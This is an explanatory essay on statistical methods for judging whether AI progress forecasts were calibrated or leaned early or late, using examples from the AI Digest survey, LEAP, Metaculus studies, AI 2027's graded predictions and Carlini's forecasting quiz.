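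The revenue miss is the largest, and some of it comes from the starting figure the survey gave respondents. That figure was $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated figure, and 3.4 times the true figure would have been $21.8 billion. The outdated figure could therefore account for about $6 billion of the $14.4 billion miss. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, faster than the doubling or tripling that many respondents had extrapolated.

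Cybench had a similar problem. AI Digest told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%.

The FrontierMath forecasts show another weakness of pooling guesses. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, and its reported score of 24% was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from those who responded after the announcement was about 10% too high. The combined median of 40% looks almost perfect because it mixes forecasts that were far too late with forecasts that were slightly too early. Someone checking this survey should compute separate ranks for the replies before and after the announcement.

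The outcome's rank also depends on who answered. AI Digest recruited mainly through its Twitter account and newsletter, and half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. A group with longer timelines would probably have guessed lower, and the same outcomes would then have ranked higher. Even AI Digest's respondents expected revenue to grow more slowly than it did.

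### Why guesses scatter less than outcomes

If you asked a thousand statisticians to guess the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, they would all say 50. Their guesses would have zero scatter, yet the outcome would differ from 50 about 92% of the time. The scatter measures only how much the statisticians disagree, because a single guess leaves out each one's own uncertainty about the outcome.

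AI forecasters disagree more than that, and LEAP gives a rough measure of how much. Its panelists state their own quartiles, so Murphy and colleagues can split the total variation in the forecasts into differences between people (51%) and each person's own uncertainty (49%).

Suppose the forecasters' guesses follow a bell curve centred on M with variance B, and each person's uncertainty around their own guess follows a bell curve with variance W. Mixing everyone's distributions in equal shares gives a pool centred on M with variance B + W. If that pool is calibrated, the outcome is a random draw from it.

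The central 80% of the guesses run from M − 1.28√B to M + 1.28√B. The chance that the outcome falls outside them is

2 × [1 − Φ(1.28 × √(B / (B + W)))],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If W were zero, this would be 2 × (1 − 0.90) = 20%, as expected of an 80% interval. With B = W, the square root is 0.707 and the limit falls to 0.906. Since Φ(0.906) is about 0.818, the chance is 2 × 0.182, or about 36%. LEAP's exact split gives the same figure.

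So more than a third of outcomes would fall outside the central 80% of a perfectly calibrated crowd's guesses. A checker who treated the scatter of those guesses as a prediction spread would wrongly conclude that the crowd was overconfident. The same mistake makes single ranks look too extreme. In this model, an outcome higher than 90% of the guesses is only at the 82nd percentile of the pool, and one higher than 99% of the guesses is at the 95th.

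The correction varies by question. Disagreement accounts for 47% of the variation in the forecasts of autonomous ride-hailing, which would put 38% of outcomes outside. It accounts for 59% in the forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales in 2027, which would put 32% outside.

Real forecasts don't follow bell curves exactly, either. For drug sales in 2040, half the experts' medians lie between 10% and 50%. With that question's split of 52% to 48%, the model implies that this range holds about 37% of the pool. Interpolating between the pooled quartiles of 8.4%, 22.8% and 53.8% gives about 44%. The scatter is still too narrow, but by less than the model implies, so the 36% is best used as a rough warning.

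The model also assumes that the pool is calibrated, not that each person is. Individuals' average squared miss equals the squared miss of the crowd's mean plus the variance of the guesses, B. If everyone's own spread were the right width, the average squared miss would be W. On LEAP's split, W equals B, so the crowd's mean would have to be exactly right every time. Real crowds are not that accurate, so the typical panelist's own spread must be too narrow. The pool is the better candidate for calibration because its spread includes disagreement between people as well as each person's uncertainty.

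Careless answers have the opposite effect because they widen the spread of forecasts. Some people in the AI Digest survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible average. Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the limit.

The best remedy is to ask people for spreads, as LEAP does. The pool's F(y) is then the average of the individual values. In the AI Digest survey, about a third of those who answered each question gave a usable interval. Of these 906 intervals, 702 (77%) contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The share ranged from 58% on revenue to 87% on two of the benchmarks, and the overall figure is based on only seven outcomes, however many people forecast them.

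LEAP publishes three kinds of spread, and the pooled distribution is the one to use for ranks. For drug sales in 2040, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 8.4% to 53.8%, so an outcome of 50% would be at about the 73rd percentile. The middle half of the experts' medians runs from 10% to 50%, which would put the same outcome at the 75th percentile. The typical expert's own quartiles are 10% and 43%, which would put it somewhere above the 75th. Many of LEAP's charts show percentiles of the experts' medians, which Murphy and colleagues warn "are not confidence intervals".

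### A single number or a scenario

Some forecasts have no spread. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027, ending with AI systems that automate coding and then rapidly become superintelligent. It includes dated figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and more. Each figure is a single point, so the checker cannot compute F(y) and can only compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace.

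For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October, six months after the scenario came out, so it grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, graded all its quantitative predictions for 2025 this way in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They conclude that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on software benchmarks was among the slowest. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

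The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the category averages because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule and which it considers less central to the pace of AI progress. That reason is sensible, but a checker should choose the averaging method before seeing the grades.

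Some of the ratios also depend on which prediction counts as the original. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph first published, which contained an error. A strict check would use the graph, since that is what readers saw in 2025, but someone judging the model itself would use the model's path.

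The speed-up that AI gives to research is harder still. By early 2026 the authors believed they had set its starting value too high in April 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project put its estimate for late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. Comparing those two figures makes progress look nearly flat, even if the speed-up grew during the year. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the score of 17% on this measure mostly reflects the changed starting value. A pace ratio mixes the error in the starting value with any error in the predicted rate of growth.

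In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note saying that newer data put the overall pace at about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. That update dropped the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the higher figure alone doesn't show that progress had sped up. Checking that would require grading the same predictions on both dates.

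A pace ratio is useful for adjusting the rest of a scenario, which is how the *AI 2027* authors use it. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to late 2027.

The ratio is much weaker evidence about the forecaster. Suppose two people both predict that a quantity will grow tenfold in a year, and it grows 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 65% of the predicted pace for both. One of them had an 80% interval from eightfold to 12.5-fold, and the other had one from twofold to fiftyfold. If their forecasts are bell-shaped on that scale, the outcome has a rank of practically 0 for the first person and 26 for the second, which is quite ordinary. A ratio of 65% can therefore come from a forecaster who always expects progress too soon, or from a sound one who was slightly unlucky.

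The trouble is worse when the scenario was never meant as a middle estimate. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because such forecasts have a long tail of late dates. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, wrote in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff had moved to 2028 by the time of publication, and that the other authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

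The effect on the ratio can be large. The forecaster with the wide interval has a median of tenfold growth and an 80th percentile of about 29-fold growth. If they write a scenario around the 29-fold path and the quantity then grows exactly tenfold, the outcome matches their median, so the rank is 50. The pace ratio, however, is log 10 / log 29, or about 69%. A reader who saw only the scenario and the ratio would conclude that the forecaster had been too early.

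These numbers are invented, and they don't show that *AI 2027*'s forecasts were well calibrated. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder, was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028, so a check of his record should use his own distribution.

Progress can also be behind a scenario on average and ahead of it on one measure. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate was five months ahead of the scenario. The August distribution had given that speed-up a probability of less than 4%, which shows how surprising it was in a way the five-month lead cannot.

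Some percentages are also point estimates. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute later corrected the wording. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who is very unsure but expects 23% on average. Without a spread around the 23%, the rank of the eventual vote can't be computed.

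## Separating a directional error from overconfidence

A checker who has a percentile rank for each question can check whether the forecasts leaned early or late and whether their spreads were too narrow or too wide, but these two faults need different tests.

All the tests below compare the ranks with the even spread that calibrated forecasts would produce. They also assume the questions are independent, which AI questions rarely are, so they understate how likely the results were to arise by chance.

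### Which test answers which question

The simplest check of direction is the sign test, in which the checker counts how many outcomes were above their forecast's median. If the medians are sound, each outcome has an even chance of being above, so the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 16 questions, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 happens by chance about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time.

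The mean rank takes into account how far each outcome was from the median, which the sign test ignores. A number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.289, so the mean of n such ranks has a standard error of 0.289/√n. For ten questions that is 0.091, or about 9 points on the 0–100 scale. A mean rank more than two standard errors from 50, below 32 or above 68, would be unusual for a calibrated forecaster.

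To check whether the forecast intervals have the right width, the checker counts how many outcomes fall inside the central 50% or 80% interval and compares that with how often a coin would land heads if its chance of heads were 50% or 80%. The count doesn't depend on the direction of the misses, so it stays the same even if the checker has swapped the codes for "faster" and "slower".

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any departure from an even spread. If the ranks are evenly spread, the share at or below any value x between 0 and 1 should be about x. The test statistic D is the largest gap between that share and x. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects an even spread when D is above about 0.41 for ten ranks, 0.33 for 16 and 0.16 for 69.

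Here are the results of the four tests for the invented forecasters from earlier. Each entry is the probability that a calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly by chance.

| Forecaster | Sign test | Mean rank | Too few inside the 80% interval | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Early or late | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Overconfident | 1.00 | 0.97 | below 0.0001 | 0.18 |

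The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not detect the forecaster's overconfidence, even though eight of ten outcomes fell outside an interval that should contain eight of ten. The largest gap is 0.33, below the 0.41 required to reject calibration. The test is weak at the ends of the scale, where overconfidence shows up, and weak everywhere when there are few ranks, so a result of "not rejected" from a small sample is poor evidence of calibration. Checking the forecaster's middle half instead of the wider interval gives weaker evidence of overconfidence. The same two outcomes are the only ones inside it, and a calibrated forecaster would get two or fewer there about 5% of the time.

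Overconfidence can also make a forecaster seem biased toward early or late dates when they aren't. The standard error of 0.289/√n is right only if the ranks are evenly spread. The overconfident forecaster's ranks cluster at the ends and have a standard deviation of 0.44. With ten questions, such a forecaster would fail the mean-rank test about one time in five even with no bias in either direction. If the width check fails, it is safer to calculate the standard error from the ranks' own standard deviation, or to use the sign test, which depends only on the forecast medians.

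A strong directional error can also look like overconfidence, because it pushes outcomes out of the central interval. Suppose a bell-shaped forecast has the right width but is centred one standard deviation too high. Its 80% interval holds only 60% of outcomes, with 39% below it and 1% above. If the centre is right but the spread is half as wide as it should be, the interval holds 48%, with 26% on each side. So the checker should report the misses on each side separately.

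### What the histograms look like

With enough ranks, a histogram shows these errors. The table gives the percentage of ranks expected in each fifth of the scale if outcomes follow a bell curve and the forecasts have the stated fault. "Early" and "late" mean that the forecast's centre is half a standard deviation too early or too late.

| Fault | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
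| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | flat |
| Early | 37 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 9 | slopes down |
| Late | 9 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 37 | slopes up |
| Spread half as wide as it should be | 34 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 34 | U |
| Spread twice as wide as it should be | 5 | 26 | 39 | 26 | 5 | hump |
| Early, and spread half as wide | 53 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 18 | lopsided U |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a forecaster who is wrong about direction, because the two faults can occur together. Both faults make the left-hand bar tall. The right-hand bar is also taller than the middle ones, which shows that the spread is too narrow.

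*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* gives conditional bias as one of the other possible causes of a U shape. Forecasts with this bias are too high in some circumstances and too low in others. If half of a forecaster's questions are one standard deviation too early and the other half one standard deviation too late, with spreads of the right width throughout, the five bars come to 30, 14, 12, 14 and 30. This histogram is hard to distinguish from one caused by spreads that are too narrow. The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who can say in advance which subjects they forecast too early should move those forecasts later, and someone who can't should widen all of their forecasts.

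Hamill's paper also warns about errors in the observations. If measurement error adds as much variance as the forecast already has, a sound 80% interval will contain only about 64% of the measured values. METR's time horizons have very wide confidence intervals, so they could easily produce a U-shaped histogram this way. Whether that counts against the forecaster depends on what they were asked to predict. Someone asked to predict METR's published figure should have allowed for METR's error.

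Chance also makes histograms more uneven than most people expect. In *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform*, Thorarinsdottir (2013) sorted 400 ranks into five bars and cautioned that even uniform ranks can look far from flat at that sample size. The expected count is 80 per bar, but a given bar will hold between about 67 and 93 ranks in nine cases out of ten. With 69 ranks, the expected count is about 14 and the same range is roughly 8 to 19.

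### Dillon's numeric questions

Dillon's 2021 study of Metaculus has the clearest published case of overconfidence without a directional error. Of the 16 resolved numeric questions he could code as faster or slower, progress was faster than predicted on 8 and slower on 8, which is the most neutral result possible in a sign test.

Only 2 of the 16 outcomes fell inside the middle half of the forecast, between the 25th and 75th percentiles, where a calibrated forecaster would expect 8. The probability of 2 or fewer is

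(1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.002,

because there is one way to have no outcomes inside, 16 ways to have one and 120 ways to have two. Both of the outcomes inside were slightly on the slow side. With high ranks meaning fast progress, the four quarters of the scale therefore hold 6, 2, 0 and 8 outcomes, which is a U with a nearly empty middle.

Dillon coded direction only roughly, so recoding a few questions could tip the 8–8 split one way. Recoding would not change the count of 2, so the finding of overconfidence is more robust than the finding of no directional error.

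The size of the fault is much less certain than its existence. Two out of 16 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 38%. If the forecasts were well centred and bell-shaped, a share of 38% would mean their spreads were about three-quarters as wide as they should have been, and the observed 12.5% would mean they were about a quarter as wide.

The details of the questions partly explain the results. The two outcomes inside the middle half were both counts of papers published on a topic in a given year, which Dillon thought forecasters could mostly get right by extending the trend. A question about how many machines would reach a given speed on Graph500, a test for supercomputers, was harder because forecasters had to predict both how many machines could reach it and whether people would keep using the test. On another question, bitcoin mining raised the price of graphics chips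 and pushed the result far outside the forecast. Events like that can speed up or slow down AI progress, so forecasters who leave them out will give ranges that are too narrow but not consistently too early or too late.

Metaculus's own data support the same conclusion. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways: the plain community prediction, and the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more confident. On 64 yes-or-no AI questions, the Metaculus prediction had the better Brier score (0.182 against 0.207). On 88 numeric and date questions, it had a slightly worse continuous ranked probability score (0.103 against 0.096). Adding confidence apparently helped on the yes-or-no questions and hurt on the others, although the weighting by past record may also have affected the scores. A Metaculus employee replying to a reader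 also said that the community had been overconfident on the numeric and date questions where it did worst, but this is weak evidence by itself because choosing the worst questions makes overconfidence likely to appear.

### Dillon's yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no questions need a different test, because the rank of each outcome is partly random. The checker can add up the probabilities to get the expected number of events, Σpᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability for question i, and compare it with the number that happened. If the questions are independent, the variance of the number of events is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

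Dillon had 41 such questions, most of them asking whether some AI development would occur by a given date. All ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. The community's median probabilities implied that 17.5 events would happen, and 11 did. The shortfall is about two standard deviations, at about three events each. Dillon calculated a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer events if the probabilities were right. This suggests the forecasts were too early.

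The result depends on whose probabilities the checker uses. The 25th-percentile probabilities for each question add up to 13.7 expected events, and 11 or fewer would then happen 25% of the time. The 2.5% figure is also one-sided, so a checker who hadn't chosen a direction beforehand should roughly double it. Dillon called the evidence weak, partly because a general slowdown in AI would hold back many of the events together.

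The Brier score did not reveal this lean. The community scored 0.2027 (lower is better), and Dillon calculated that perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same probabilities would expect to score 0.2032. The scores can match despite the lean because an event that doesn't happen improves the scores of forecasts below 50% and worsens those of forecasts above 50%. A calibrated forecaster would expect 0.21 from either a 30% or a 70% forecast, but if the event doesn't happen, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.49. When too few events happen at all probability levels, the gains on the unlikely ones can offset the losses on the likely ones.

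So in the same study, the numeric forecasts were sharply overconfident with no lean, while the yes-or-no forecasts had a modest early lean and no visible overconfidence. A single verdict on "Metaculus on AI" would hide this difference. Dillon's date questions mostly hadn't resolved, so checking them requires other methods.

A logistic regression can check the confidence of yes-or-no forecasts. Prieto used one on 23 resolved questions from an earlier Metaculus series, run in late 2019 and early 2020. The regression converts each forecast to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and estimates the multiplier b that best fits the outcomes. A calibrated forecaster has b = 1, and a multiplier below 1 means that the forecasts were too extreme. Prieto reported 1/b as 0.483, so b was about 2.1. At that value, events given a 70% chance would happen about 85% of the time, which would mean the forecasters were too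 timid. But the 95% interval for 1/b runs from 0.145 to 1.001, which just includes the calibrated value of 1, and Prieto called the evidence very weak. His model has no constant term, so it does not measure directional error.

### A tournament in which opposite errors cancelled

Prieto mainly studied the AI progress tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Its questions had time horizons from six months to more than six years, and its prize money should have encouraged careful forecasting. By June 2023, Metaculus had clearly resolved 69 of the 111 questions.

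For all 69 of the Metaculus prediction's ranks at closing, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test didn't reject an even spread at the 5% level. Prieto then split the questions into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | best scores on machine-learning tests | expected too little progress (late) |
| Computing power | performance of graphics chips per dollar, total power of the TOP500 supercomputers | expected too much (early) |
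| Publications | number of new papers in a subfield by a given date | expected too much (early) |
| Economic indicators | market value of technology companies, weight of IT in the S&P 500 | slightly early, but consistent with no error |

He computed a 95% interval for the mean rank in each category, using the spread of the ranks. The interval for benchmarks didn't overlap those for computing power or publications, but overlapped the one for economic indicators by 2 percentage points. A regression with benchmarks as the baseline gave lower ranks for the other three categories, with all p-values below 0.01. The small overlap for economic indicators doesn't contradict the regression, because two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the means is statistically significant.

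A pooled test can easily miss errors of this kind. Suppose half the questions are late by half a standard deviation and half are early by the same amount. Averaging the rows in the table of shapes gives bars of 23, 18, 18, 18 and 23 percent. With 69 questions, each end bar would hold about two more ranks than the 14 expected, which is well within chance variation. But the mean ranks of the two halves would be 64 and 36. With 34 or 35 questions in each half, both means are nearly three standard errors from 50. Testing each half separately would therefore probably reveal both errors, which the pooled test would probably miss.

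Hamill's weather example is an extreme case of the same danger, because its three students are all biased and yet their combined histogram is nearly flat. Gneiting and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, complete probabilistic calibration, which requires the ranks to be uniform within every subsequence of the forecasts as well as overall. No one can check every subset of 69 questions, and some would look bad by chance anyway. A workable substitute is to check a few subsets chosen in advance, such as Prieto's categories.

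Thorarinsdottir shows that a pooled histogram can fail to reveal a wrong model even in a larger sample. In one simulation, 73 points were scattered over a square, more densely on one side, and one of the models being tested wrongly assumed an even scatter. The square was divided into 400 cells, and the histogram of the cells' ranks looked no worse for the wrong model than for the right one. A map of the same ranks did show a slight skew from one side of the square to the other. The histogram revealed the error only when the simulation covered ten times the area.

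Another of Prieto's findings suggests that the pooled ranks may have been less even than the test implies. When a forecast was too early, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the ranks were evenly spread, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median would be that low. Suppose 33 of the 69 outcomes were below the median and 17 of those were below the 10th percentile. Then about 25% of all outcomes would be below the 10th percentile, instead of the expected 10%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test might not detect this, because the gap is about 15 percentage points and the test needs about 16. Yet a calibrated forecaster would get 17 or more outcomes that low less than once in 2,000 tries. Prieto's post doesn't give the actual counts, but anyone with his spreadsheet could settle this by counting the ranks in each tail.

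The accuracy scores were also mediocre. Prieto used a logarithmic score that compares the probability density a forecast put on the true value with that of a flat distribution over the question's range. The average was 0.701 on a base-2 scale, so the typical forecast put about 1.6 times as much density on the true value as the flat distribution. The average for all resolved numeric and date questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much. Accuracy didn't vary noticeably with the time between closing and resolution, or with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100.

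About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution. Muehlbacher, the Metaculus researcher, cautioned against reading this as a narrow win over chance. The share of forecasts that win is a poor guide to skill. Even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three, because it gives unlikely totals such as 2 or 12 less probability than the flat forecast does, and so scores worse when they come up.

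### Whether the category split was real

In an August 2023 comment on the study, Muehlbacher asked how much of the split was a statistical artefact and how much was a lasting bias. Specifically, he asked how likely Metaculus would be to underestimate benchmark progress again on a similar number of new questions.

Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but he didn't give a number for new questions. He wrote that forecasters might have learned to expect more progress, and he thought that he and others already had to some extent. He added that AI progress might also slow down, though he wouldn't bet on that.

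He was less sure that forecasters had expected too much in the other categories. Those categories had fewer questions, and the largest misses on computing power came from a rise in the price of graphics chips, which he attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Both causes were temporary. A single price shock can make several related forecasts wrong in the same direction, so the low ranks for computing power may reflect one surprise rather than a general tendency to expect too much.

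Given the reply, the benchmark error is the better supported half of the split, but the direction of one past error is weak ground for adjusting future forecasts. Metaculus responded sensibly by opening a question on the mean rank of benchmark questions that had not yet resolved. A mean near 0.5 would indicate no lean toward early or late, and a higher one would indicate that forecasters were still late. Metaculus fixed the category and the measure before the outcomes were known, so nobody could choose them to fit the result.

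Forecasts can err in opposite directions even within a natural category such as benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the best system beat the median forecast on Cybench but fell short of it on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same pattern among its own staff. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and did particularly well on Cybench relative to other forecasters, but his worst question was SWE-bench Verified, where he expected too much progress. Averaging ranks across both tests would combine forecasts that were too late with forecasts that were too early.

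### Testing the width before the outcomes are known

The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini found a way to test for overconfidence without waiting for outcomes. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions about what AI would do by 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions. For the rest, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

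One question asked readers to give a range for the share of other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. They could have answered 0 to 100% and been certain to be right. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, plotted the readers' ranges and found that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them, so at least half the readers would be wrong whatever happened.

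Suppose 40% of people give a range of 50–80, 35% give 85–99, and 25% give 70–90. An outcome of 75 would fall inside the first and third ranges, which together account for 65% of people. No outcome would fall inside more people's ranges, so at least 35% of the ranges must miss. The checker can calculate this 65% ceiling from the ranges alone.

A ceiling of 50% on a single question, meaning that no outcome could fall inside more than half of the 90% ranges, doesn't prove that the group was overconfident. People with sound 90% ranges miss a tenth of the time, and they may all miss on the same questions. But half or more of them can miss on at most a fifth of the questions, because that already brings their average miss rate to 10% (0.5 × 0.2). Carlini reported that the overconfidence was consistent across all his questions. If the ceiling was close to 50% on most of them, his readers' ranges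 were too narrow as a group, whatever the outcomes.

The method can't identify which readers were overconfident, since those who gave wide ranges may turn out to be right. It also can't show whether the group was early or late, because that depends on the outcomes. Carlini remarked that OpenAI's o3 model probably already scored above 90% on the contest question, which would suggest that readers who had placed their ranges lower were wrong, but the ranges alone couldn't have shown this.

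His result contrasts with the AI Digest survey, in which 77% of the usable 80% intervals contained the outcome. The survey had different respondents, who were forecasting about a year ahead instead of two to five. Long-range forecasts need much wider spreads, and people may not widen theirs enough.

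## How much a few correlated questions can show

Many checks of AI forecasts rest on a handful of outcomes, which can easily all fall on the same side of the forecast medians by chance. Suppose four outcomes all land above the medians. If the medians are sound, the chance of all four landing on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, counting both sides because four outcomes below the medians would have been just as striking. The chance falls to 0.063 for five outcomes and 0.031 for six. At the usual 5% level, a two-sided sign test therefore can't detect a lean with five or fewer questions. With six to eight, it can do so only if every outcome falls on the same side.

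The mean rank gives more information from a small sample. If the forecasts are calibrated, four independent ranks will average 78 or more, or 22 or less, only about 5% of the time. But a forecaster with sound medians can easily reach 78 by luck if their spreads are too narrow.

### How many questions it takes to find a real lean

Even with a sample large enough to detect a lean, a test may still miss it most of the time. A test's power is the chance that it detects an error of a given size. Suppose a forecaster is late enough that their true mean rank is 0.65 instead of 0.5, and a checker wants an 80% chance of detecting this error at the 5% level.

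The mean of n independent ranks has a standard error of 0.289/√n. The test rejects calibration when the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. To pass that line four times in five, the true mean has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the error of 0.15 must equal 2.80 standard errors:

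0.15 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.289/√n

n = (2.80 × 0.289 / 0.15)² ≈ 29.

The same calculation for other errors gives these numbers. The middle column assumes bell-shaped forecasts of the right width.

| True mean rank | How late the forecast's centre is, in standard deviations | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.18 | 262 |
| 60 | 0.36 | 65 |
| 65 | 0.54 | 29 |
| 70 | 0.74 | 16 |
| 75 | 0.95 | 10 |
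| 80 | 1.19 | 7 |

Detecting an error half as large takes four times as many questions. An error that can be detected with 29 questions using the mean rank would take about 43 using the sign test. Overconfidence is no easier to detect. If 80% intervals really contain only 60% of outcomes, it takes about 36 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

Errors detected in small samples also look larger than they are. With ten questions, a forecaster whose true mean rank is 65 fails the test a little more than a third of the time. The test rejects only when the observed mean is about 68 or higher (or 32 or lower), so every correct detection overstates how late this forecaster is.

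Other projects that judge forecasters set minimum sample sizes. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast the results of studies, ranks users on one accuracy measure only after they have made 10 numeric forecasts across at least 5 studies. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, lists a system, even provisionally, only after at least 225 questions from its datasets have resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its set of 1,417 questions can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. These projects compare forecasters with one another rather than testing whether one group's forecasts lean early or late, but a check of AI forecasts with four or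 ten outcomes is very small by any of these standards.

### Why thirty questions can be worth three

All the numbers so far apply only if the questions are independent, and AI questions rarely are. One new model can set records on many benchmarks at once, and a new training method can improve every company's models within months. Other outcomes share causes such as the price of graphics chips or a change in METR's method.

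Let ρ be the correlation between the ranks of any two questions, and σ² the variance of a single rank. The variance of the mean of n ranks is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary σ²/n. Otherwise, the mean is only as precise as the mean of a smaller number of independent ranks, the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Thirty questions with a correlation of 0.3 give about as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or 3.1, independent questions. The standard error of the mean rank rises from 5 points to 16. A checker who ignored the correlation would reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

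Adding questions from the same year adds little information. At the same correlation ρ, 10 questions are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, 100 to 3.26 and 1,000 to 3.33, and the limit is 1/ρ. More questions average out the luck specific to each benchmark, but not the luck of the year, which they all share. A calibrated forecaster in an unusually fast year and a forecaster who is always late can produce the same set of high ranks, and adding more questions from that year won't make it possible to distinguish them.

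Spreading the questions over several years works much better. The table divides 30 questions evenly among years, with a correlation of 0.3 within each year and none between years. The last column gives the true mean rank that a checker would have about an 80% chance of detecting. The figure for one year is rough because the bell-curve approximation is poor for such a small effective sample.

| How the 30 questions are spread | Effective sample size | Standard error of the mean rank | Detectable mean rank |
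|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in one year | 3.1 | 16 | 96 |
| 10 in each of 3 years | 8.1 | 10 | 78 |
| 6 in each of 5 years | 12 | 8 | 73 |
| 3 in each of 10 years | 19 | 7 | 69 |
| 1 in each of 30 years | 30 | 5 | 65 |

A checker would need 16 years of three questions each, 48 in all, to reach an effective sample of 29. Even at 30 questions a year, it would take ten years and 300 questions. Economists have records of that length. Dixon's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* covers the forecasts that NIESR, a British economic research institute, made between 1992 and 2023, and finds that the institute significantly over-predicted GDP growth. Public tournaments on AI progress go back only a few years, and models saturate most AI benchmarks long before anyone could ask about them for ten years in a row.

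Assuming no correlation between years also overstates how much the forecasts can show. Forecasts made on one day for 2023, 2024 and 2025 tend to be wrong in the same direction, because progress that surprises the forecasters in the first year usually carries over into the next two. For the years to be separate tests, forecasters need to make a new forecast each year, after seeing how the last one turned out.

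Asking about a wider variety of outcomes lowers the correlation between questions. If 15 of the 30 questions were about benchmarks and 15 about something unrelated to them, the effective sample size for one year would rise from 3.1 to 5.8. But forecasts of unrelated outcomes may have different errors, as with the benchmark and computing-power questions in Open Philanthropy's tournament, and then the overall mean error doesn't show the error for either group.

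Having more people answer the same questions adds less evidence than their number suggests, because their forecasts are all checked against the same outcomes. Their answers do improve the combined forecast, and combining works best when the separate forecasts' errors aren't highly correlated (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues 2020, *Forecasting*). Including forecasters from other backgrounds helps show whether an error is specific to one group or common to most. Comparing two groups on the same questions is also more precise than testing either group alone, since much of the year's luck affects both and cancels out.

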